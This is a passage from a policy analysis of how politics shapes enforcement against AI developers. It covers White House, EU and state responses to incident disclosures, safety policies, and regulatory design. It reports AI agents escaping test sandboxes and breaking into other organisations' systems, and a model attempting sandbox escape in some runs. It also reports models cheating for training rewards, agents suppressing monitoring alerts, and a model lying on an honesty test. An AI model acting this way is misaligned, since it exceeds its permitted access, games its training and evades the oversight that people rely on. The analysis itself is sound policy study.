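Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the government's reply the same day. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI, described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems and told Anthropic to help anyone it had harmed. It also told every AI company to report incidents immediately, which it said was "not optional". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that ten days earlier the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the new demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

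Anthropic's report clearly triggered the demand, but there is little evidence that officials singled the company out. Although they rebuked it by name, the reporting duty covers everyone, and the company has so far received only that reprimand, not a fine. One of the force's co-chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic in March, so the company made its admission partly to an official who had already opposed it.

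OpenAI provides an imperfect comparison. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI's agents had tried to hack US government sites. That sounds worse than filling in visa forms, yet the mandate came only after Anthropic's report two weeks later. However, the administration was still setting up its new force in late September, and OpenAI's run of bad news had probably already made officials more willing to act.

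The demand leaves officials wide discretion because they did not define an incident, set a penalty, or offer lighter treatment to companies that come forward. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, including failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misconduct. No company could report all of those immediately. Read literally, the demand may put every leading developer in breach, and officials would then decide whose breach matters. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work on a 120-day timetable, so clearer terms may follow.

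### Europe's response to the same disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the European Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported this in October, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has no known political quarrel with either company, so its response gives some idea of what companies may face after disclosure when American politics is not a factor.

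Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Any case would face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models were being tested when they escaped. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk.

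Disclosure can evidently hurt a developer even when the regulator isn't biased against that developer, so if developers publish less in 2027, American politics will be only one possible cause.

AI agents from the two companies that may face investigation attacked other organisations, and an honest regulator would want to know why. These companies have also said the most about such incidents, which can make an investigation look like a penalty for candour. But the Commission questioned other companies too. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

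Nobody can tell whether the quieter companies are safer, because a developer that has had no break-ins looks the same from outside as one that never searched its logs. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, names Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The summary is machine-written, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Meta would be a useful test, because the reported investigations do not include it.

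Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty, since both had incidents. Anthropic found most of its known cases itself, while other people exposed several of OpenAI's. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems. The Commission's reported plans are similar for both companies, so Anthropic's greater openness does not seem to have brought it harsher or milder treatment in Europe. That could change if an investigation reaches the stage of setting a fine.

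### Why Anthropic kept reporting

After the Pentagon's ban and the export controls, Anthropic published incident reports in July, September and October, and looked for break-ins that nobody had accused it of. This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, in which hostile enforcement silences the company it targets.

In the model, a developer should still report despite this if hidden incidents are likely enough to come out. If Birch, the disfavoured developer in the earlier examples, expects officials to charge the agreed $500 million for a reported violation half the time and the full $1,000 million the other half, reporting costs it $750 million on average. Birch should then still report if it sees more than a 75% chance of being caught. The earlier example assumed that only 5% of hidden incidents would ever lead to a penalty, which may be about right when an AI model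 deceives its own developer in private but is far too low when an agent leaves traces on other people's servers. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to an attack four months after it happened, for example.

Legal duties explain less of this disclosure than one might expect. LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of incident California requires developers to report involve physical harm that has already occurred. These break-ins caused no known physical harm. EU legislators wrote their definition of a serious incident with other kinds of AI product in mind, and it may leave out many cyberattacks, although the Commission reads it more broadly. LawAI also sees a plausible argument that American computer-crime law covers break-ins by a developer's agents. A published report could therefore help a prosecutor, which makes Anthropic's openness more surprising.

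Government pressure may have made Anthropic more willing to disclose. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic had promised officials that it would report malicious activity and serious bypasses. It was also arguing in court that the Pentagon could trust it, and its case would have suffered badly if someone else had found a break-in that it had hidden. Anthropic sells itself on safety, so it had customers to reassure as well. These motives would apply even if officials treated Anthropic unfairly.

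Selective enforcement might still influence what a company leaves out, even if it doesn't silence the company. In October Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and gave less detail than it normally would, both to protect their systems and because some of them had asked it to. Those are good reasons, but a company worried about hostile officials might give the same ones. Mills reports that many of the episodes under review at both companies are still not public. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published more of them under a friendlier government.

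### What developers publish about their models

Incident reports are irregular, so a fairer comparison uses system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 records that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. The company stressed that these tasks could not be solved any other way. Critics could still easily quote the figure against Anthropic, which published it six months after the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk.

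Companies on better terms with Washington have sometimes published weaker evidence. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards its policy required. Later in the report, it conceded that those measures might not appear to meet the policy's standard. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system the same month without publishing new risk tests. A spokesperson first pointed to the tests of an older model, then mentioned additional tests that Google had not published.

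Broader rankings of developers do not closely match their political standing. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. In December 2025 xAI scored 14, close to the bottom, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all in the middle. The average had fallen to about 40 from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also made the criteria stricter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index that reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is the developer the government likes least, while Google and OpenAI's chief executive both donated to Trump's inauguration.

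xAI's low score fits the idea that a well-connected company can afford to say little. But it is one company, and a young one that had published little to begin with.

### Safety policies under competition

Anthropic made its most important policy change in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. It dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready.

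The details suggest a cause other than political pressure, despite the timing. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were the ones the Pentagon wanted removed. The company attributed the change to competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added that strict thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Companies may prefer to blame their rivals, but Karnofsky's admission is unflattering to Anthropic itself.

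Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a second, less detailed document to comply with it. Gallagher notes that the detailed policy remained voluntary, while the legally binding one attached no firm safeguards to its risk levels. A company might do this because it fears that officials will use every promise against it, or equally because of ordinary legal advice, since promises are riskier when breaking them can bring a fine.

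Other developers loosened their commitments too. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. Companies in and out of political favour all loosened their policies within a few months, so a shared pressure is a likelier cause than politically selective enforcement. Selective enforcement could still have made matters worse by reducing some companies' fear of punishment, but nothing in these cases shows that it did.

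### Safety work and what it cost

None of the leading developers publishes a safety budget, or a count of its safety staff that outsiders could track from year to year. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety spending rose or fell at any of them after the government's 2026 actions. The only evidence available is a few partial figures and some costly decisions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most specific figures. In an effort that began in early April, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also froze changes to the simulated tasks it uses to train models for about a month, and during that time flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, some because a model could earn rewards by cheating.

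This was a month after the Pentagon's ban. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, explains it better than the ban does, though the company may have wanted to deny hostile officials a pretext, as the theory allows. Anthropic says that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's own use of agents had outgrown its old controls. The training problems arose separately, because the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

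The export controls had a more direct effect. Before the Commerce Department lifted them, Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and committed resources to joint research with the government. The cost is not public. Anthropic described the reported bypass as minor, so the stronger safeguards may have added little protection. The July break-ins came from a different weakness, the tests run by outside partners, which the company admits its spring security drive missed. An official order can make a company spend more on safety, but the company will tend to spend it on whatever alarmed the officials.

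OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was at least as expensive. It paused part of the training of its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to safety and security. The company mentions "significant cost and delays" but gives no amounts. In September, after the further revelations, it announced another pause in training its most capable models. A company that relied on political allies for protection would have had little reason to do this. The incident and the public attention to it seem to have changed safety work at both companies far more than their standing with the White House did.

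### Political spending

Political spending is easier to follow because the law requires much of it to be disclosed. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each gave up to $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, personally gave $1 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main fundraising group supporting Trump. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also among the backers of Leading the Future, which launched that August with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

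On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's ultimatum. The group supports AI safeguards and backs candidates from both parties. Federal filings show that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from roughly $0.7 million for Anthropic and $1.8 million for OpenAI in 2024.

In the worked example, a developer bought loyalty for $5 million because it was cheaper than a $20 million safety measure. The real sums are large enough to make that trade plausible, but nobody can check whether it happened without knowing what the same companies spent on safety. Much of the money also had another purpose, since groups like Leading the Future want to change the rules for the whole industry. A gift to the president's own fund comes closer to buying goodwill for one company. If Brockman's gift was meant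 to buy leniency for OpenAI, it did not stop officials from delaying GPT-5.6.

### The "woke AI" order

Politics could also affect safety work in ways that don't involve money. Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that the Trump administration made safeguards a political liability by calling them ideological. His main example is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025.

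Gregory argues that the order influenced companies through reputation and contracts, though he accepts that it did not change what they may do with their products. Once officials describe a protection as ideology, a company can remove it and call the removal a correction. Government work can be worth billions, so a developer that keeps its protections risks losing contracts to one that doesn't. Each developer would prefer that both keep their protections, but neither can count on the other to do so. Gregory calls this a prisoner's dilemma and says the government maintains it through its incentives.

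Trump's stated reason for the order was accuracy. He cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and he blamed diversity programmes. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private products but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. The image generator's errors were real, and a government may reasonably want its software to get history right. Critics can fairly reply that "neutral" is a vague standard and that political appointees apply it.

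The Pentagon dispute supports part of Gregory's argument. Trump called Anthropic "woke" after it defended its limits on surveillance and weapons, which have little to do with diversity programmes. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement at about the same time. But Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so at least one company did not make the choice Gregory considers rational.

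Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites the closure of safety teams, including Microsoft's ethics unit in 2023 and OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024. Both closed before Trump returned to office, so neither the order nor the label can have caused the closures.

The administration has also demanded more safeguards when it feared cyberattacks. In June it took Fable offline because someone had got past its protections, and in October it told every developer to "implement concrete safeguards". A developer that read those two decisions would probably conclude that officials welcome limits on how hackers and foreign governments can use a model, but resent limits on their own use.

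## Enforcers and rules that limit political selection

Political loyalty can decide a case only when officials have discretion over it. Removing all discretion would be a mistake, because inspectors who choose their own targets often find the worst offenders. But some institutions let officials respond to danger while making it harder for them to reward friends or punish critics.

### Published criteria and reasons

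Published criteria help outsiders compare similar cases. If the White House released its framework for vetting models, a developer could point out that officials had held back its model while a rival's model that met the same description went on sale. Written reasons give a court something to test, as the Pentagon's memo did in Anthropic's case before Judge Lin.

Criteria alone don't prevent favouritism. Exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods had official criteria, yet donations to the president's party still raised a company's chances of approval. Researchers could detect this because they could see who had applied and what officials decided. The exemption programme for steel tariffs, which an inspector general oversaw, showed no such pattern, so criteria probably work best when someone outside the agency reviews the decisions.

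A criterion is also of little use if outsiders can't tell which companies meet it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which by May 2026 tracked only three models above that threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list relies on outside estimates and is probably incomplete. Anthropic isn't on it but has published a document to comply with the law. If California never enforced the law against a company, outsiders might not know whether officials were favouring it or the law didn't apply to it.

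Legislators anticipated the problem, and the law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027 and to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

The EU sets its threshold for the strictest duties ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. That power lets officials cover a small but dangerous model, but also single out a company. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to ask the legislature for a new law before extending the rules to developers of smaller models. CSIS calls that route longer but more democratic.

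### Regulators with their own money and experts

A regulator is harder to pressure when the people who judge a model don't depend on officials who want a particular answer for their jobs or budgets. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, has little of this protection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were answering to the White House, and that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

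The center also has a small budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. FedScoop reported that the appropriation was unchanged from the previous two years. IFP estimates that even a minimal center, running basic evaluations and setting baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Axios reported a higher IFP estimate, $84 million, which is more than five times the current budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body at $67–155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set it up.

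Both groups want a bigger center, so they have little reason to estimate low. But the current budget falls short of even IFP's minimum. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill to put the center into law. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

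More money would help make a regulator more competent, and incompetence was one possible explanation for the June export controls. A regulator without its own testers depends on whoever brings it a report, which could be a company's rival. But money wouldn't stop the White House from ignoring or hiding a test result. Anthropic says the center's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards, but the public can't check this. Publishing such assessments would cost little, and it would be awkward for officials to shut down a model that the government's experts had just praised.

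Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will register developers and charge them fees to pay for oversight, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The fees protect the office from hostile budget cuts but make it depend on a handful of companies. If five developers shared the cost equally, losing one would remove a fifth of the budget. The office will have a steady income but not much political independence, because the department still answers to the governor.

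Formal independence also offers only limited protection against political selection. The Securities and Exchange Commission is formally independent of the White House, yet it changed course on cryptocurrency under new leaders, and its career staff may have had their own political biases.

Experts who could staff a regulator are scarce, and AI companies also want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, reports that since working on it, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Officials who expect to work for a developer may go easy on it, though that would be ordinary regulatory capture more than political selection.

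Governments can also give regulators a personal stake in safety. In Chinese provinces that denied promotion to officials who missed safety targets, deaths fell most at politically connected companies. Copying this for AI would be risky, because officials whose careers depended on having few incidents would have a strong reason to discourage reports. The catastrophes that matter most may also be too rare to count over one career. It might be safer to reward officials for investigating reports quickly, or for findings that later random checks confirm.

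### Auditors and employees as witnesses

In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution far more honestly once plants could no longer choose and pay them. American legislators have mostly backed away from requiring outside checks. California's legislature amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require an outside evaluator, but removed the requirement from the final text, according to CSIS. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, but it exempts developers whose model resembles one already considered safe enough and developers who can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

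An honest audit protects against favouritism only if someone other than the official who favours the company sees it. Sending the findings to a legislature as well, or publishing a summary, would at least show others when a regulator excused a violation.

Employees can reveal what an auditor misses. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping covered employees from reporting, openly or anonymously, when those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that whistleblowers can sue to enforce these protections but can win only injunctions and legal fees, so someone who gave up a well-paid career would get no damages.

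California's whistleblower protection is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers such a risk while doing other work may not qualify. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, a general directive on whistleblowing already applies, and CSIS considers it quite strict.

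Whistleblowers at a developer can expose a hidden incident, but usually only an official can expose a regulator who knew about it and did nothing. California exempts incident reports and employee reports from its public records law, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised totals. There are good security reasons for this, but if an attorney general ignored a report about a political ally, the public would see only those totals.

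### Courts and deadlines

Judges can set aside a biased decision, but often not quickly enough. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within a month, but the D.C. Circuit took almost seven months from the designation to uphold the exclusion, and the two courts disagreed about the motive. Anthropic negotiated an end to the June export controls after 18 days, long before an ordinary lawsuit could have finished, so no judge examined the evidence.

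This would change if every restriction on a model expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Officials would have had to present their case against Fable by June 26, the day they let more than 100 organisations use Mythos again. But a judge with two weeks to review a classified file might defer to them, and if the court ran out of time, a dangerous model could go back on sale by default.

State laws involve a judge earlier than the EU's AI Act does. Under the penalty clause of California's SB 53 (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026), the attorney general can recover a fine only through a civil action, so he has to persuade a court before the company pays anything. In the EU, the Commission sets the fine itself. Article 101 of the AI Act requires it to share its preliminary findings and hear the company first. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can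 cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Three laws and their enforcers

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general, with rules from the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
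| Who can face penalties | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same revenue threshold | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Review | A court decides the penalty | A court decides the penalty | Court of Justice, after the fine |
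| Enforcement so far | No known penalty; suit against OpenAI under other laws | None | Requests for information; formal cases reportedly in preparation |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The law still has a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with fifteen days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the new office can write its own rules, so it could still make the law stricter or clearer.

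In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Whistleblowers in California can sue to enforce their own protections, but if the attorney general excuses a developer that hid an incident or ignored its safety policy, nobody else can seek to fine the developer under the law. That makes the choice of attorney general unusually important, and both states make it in partisan elections.

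In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied this. The two disagreed over ambiguous wording that OpenAI had written itself, a predictable weakness of a law that enforces each company's own policy.

The Hugging Face break-in then fell outside SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it to cover models still in training or testing. The company asked for a requirement to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

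### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. On November 16 it sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details.

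The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, far less than the $1 million available under SB 53, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 losses of control would give $200,000, while counting each of a million Californians misled by a safety promise would give $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Old, general laws apply to every company, which Dickinson argued was in their favour, but terms as broad as "unfair" and "nuisance" also leave an enforcer plenty of choice.

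OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. This claim has some support. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. Bonta is a Democrat, and OpenAI's leaders have given heavily to Trump.

OpenAI's conduct still seems a better explanation than politics. Meta also donated to Trump's inauguration, so a partisan looking for Trump donors to punish could have sued it too. OpenAI had more known incidents, outsiders exposed several of them, and it allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry. The best test would be how California responded if Anthropic or Meta refused to provide the same information.

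OpenAI also has critics in both parties. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* describes a suit that Florida's Republican attorney general brought in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, and Boone reports that at least eight states are already suing the company over harm to users. These cases concern a different product and different injuries, so they are weak evidence of Bonta's motives, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's legal troubles come from one party's grudge.

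The suit may discourage disclosure even if it is fair. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses the company of a lack of transparency. OpenAI's rivals could conclude that officials will use both their publications and their silence against them. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because its penalty clause ties fines to severity but doesn't reduce them for companies that voluntarily disclose problems.

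### Does a second enforcer help?

A company with friends in one government may have none in another, so a second enforcer can restore deterrence, but only if its penalties are large enough. In the earlier example, friends in Washington cut Alder's chance of a penalty to 20%, so a $20 million safety measure saved it only $12 million in expected fines. Suppose California also has a 60% chance of penalising a violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The measure would then save Alder just $36,000 more. An even-handed European Commission that could fine Alder $1 billion would add $36 million to the savings, and Alder would buy the measure.

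Birch's position is different because even an honest regulator in Brussels can't undo a retaliatory penalty imposed in Washington. If a second government is as hostile as the first, Birch's expected penalties double from $420 million to $840 million. The safety measure would then save Birch $24 million, slightly more than it costs, so Birch would have a reason to buy it if the company stayed in business. Having many enforcers therefore protects the public against favouritism better than it protects a company against retaliation, and a company facing retaliation would get more help from a court than from another regulator.

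The second enforcer may also act for political reasons. An attorney general running for re-election gains attention by suing an unpopular company, and once one state publishes its evidence, others can follow more easily. The European Commission doesn't face voters in the same way, but it negotiates trade with the United States. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened trade retaliation. According to press reports at the time, the Commission had delayed the fine for several days after its trade commissioner objected. That kind of pressure could help or hurt an American developer, depending on whether Washington chose to defend the company.

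Enforcers can also share information. SB 53 lets California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer that trusts California but fears the federal government has to assume that both may read its reports, so its willingness to report will depend on the recipient it trusts least. Rules on how recipients may use a report, like those that protect pilots, would help more than rules on who receives it first.

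Private groups can also act as enforcers, without any official's permission. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported in November that a coalition of safety and consumer groups had sued five leading AI companies together to halt further development. Whatever the suit's merits, suing all five avoids the complaint that one company is being singled out for what the whole industry does.

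### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer enforcers. CSIS traces several attempts to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws but dropped it. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework to replace existing and future state laws.

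The case for a single national law is reasonable. Developers sell the same model in every state, and fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would add a lot of paperwork for little extra safety. A national law would also stop an ambitious state official from setting policy for the whole country. Supporters could fairly cite OpenAI, which several states are already suing.

In November 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress opposing a preemption clause in the annual defence bill (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that states must be free to protect their residents, especially children, though they were also defending their own powers.

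Whether preemption increases political selection depends largely on what replaces the state laws. A federal statute with published criteria and court review could treat companies more equally than several elected prosecutors do. If the present informal arrangement continued instead, the White House would be almost the only American authority over frontier models, and a developer it favoured would face little risk of enforcement in the United States. The threat to withhold funds creates a similar risk of favouritism among states, since officials would decide which laws counted as "onerous".

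SB 53 includes a gentler alternative, which lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law. This spares developers duplicate paperwork, while the state attorney general can still sue even if the federal government doesn't enforce its standard.

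Developers can challenge state laws in court themselves. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes xAI's challenge to a separate disclosure law, filed before the law took effect. xAI argued that the law would unconstitutionally destroy its trade secrets. A company can challenge a statute, but it may have nothing to challenge when the White House makes an informal request.

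### Proposals for the power to stop a model

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Any restriction would require disclosure, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so officials couldn't avoid them by returning to export controls when the new law was inconvenient. The think tank calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at parts of this proposal.

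The congressional override is probably the weakest safeguard. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has generally been unable to cancel an executive action without passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to protect a company the president disliked. An automatic expiry date would be stronger, because officials would need someone else's agreement to continue the restriction.

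Londoño opposes giving officials any general power to approve models before release. He thinks this power would invite capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty no matter who held it, and he cites times when the Food and Drug Administration imposed extra drug reviews for political reasons. He wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks, and to subject regulators to oversight.

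The disagreement is about whether a new legal power would replace the informal ones or add to them. If officials gained a formal approval process and kept export controls and supply chain labels, they would have one more power to use against Birch. But refusing to create the process wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because the government used a power it already had. Both think tanks want Congress to bind the executive, so on that point they are closer than their politics suggest.

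A third approach moves much of the judgement out of government. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims when customers misuse their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball thinks this system would adapt faster than a central regulator. Ball wrote the proposal before joining OpenAI, which could benefit from it.

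The scheme would appeal to a company in Birch's position because no single official would decide whether the company was safe. If one certifier came under political pressure, Birch could go to another, and if it stayed out of the scheme, it would face only ordinary lawsuits. Hostile officials could still threaten to withdraw a certifier's authorisation, but they would have to threaten each certifier in turn.

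If certifiers compete, a developer could shop for the most lenient one, which is the problem Gujarat had. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. Assigning certifiers at random would address the problem more directly, but it would remove most of the competition Ball wants and take away Birch's freedom to change certifiers.

The legal protection in Ball's scheme also has a drawback, because it would block some lawsuits by injured people, which are one of the few threats that Alder's political friends can't remove. However, the protection covers only misuse by customers. If a developer's own agents broke into another company during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim could still sue the developer.
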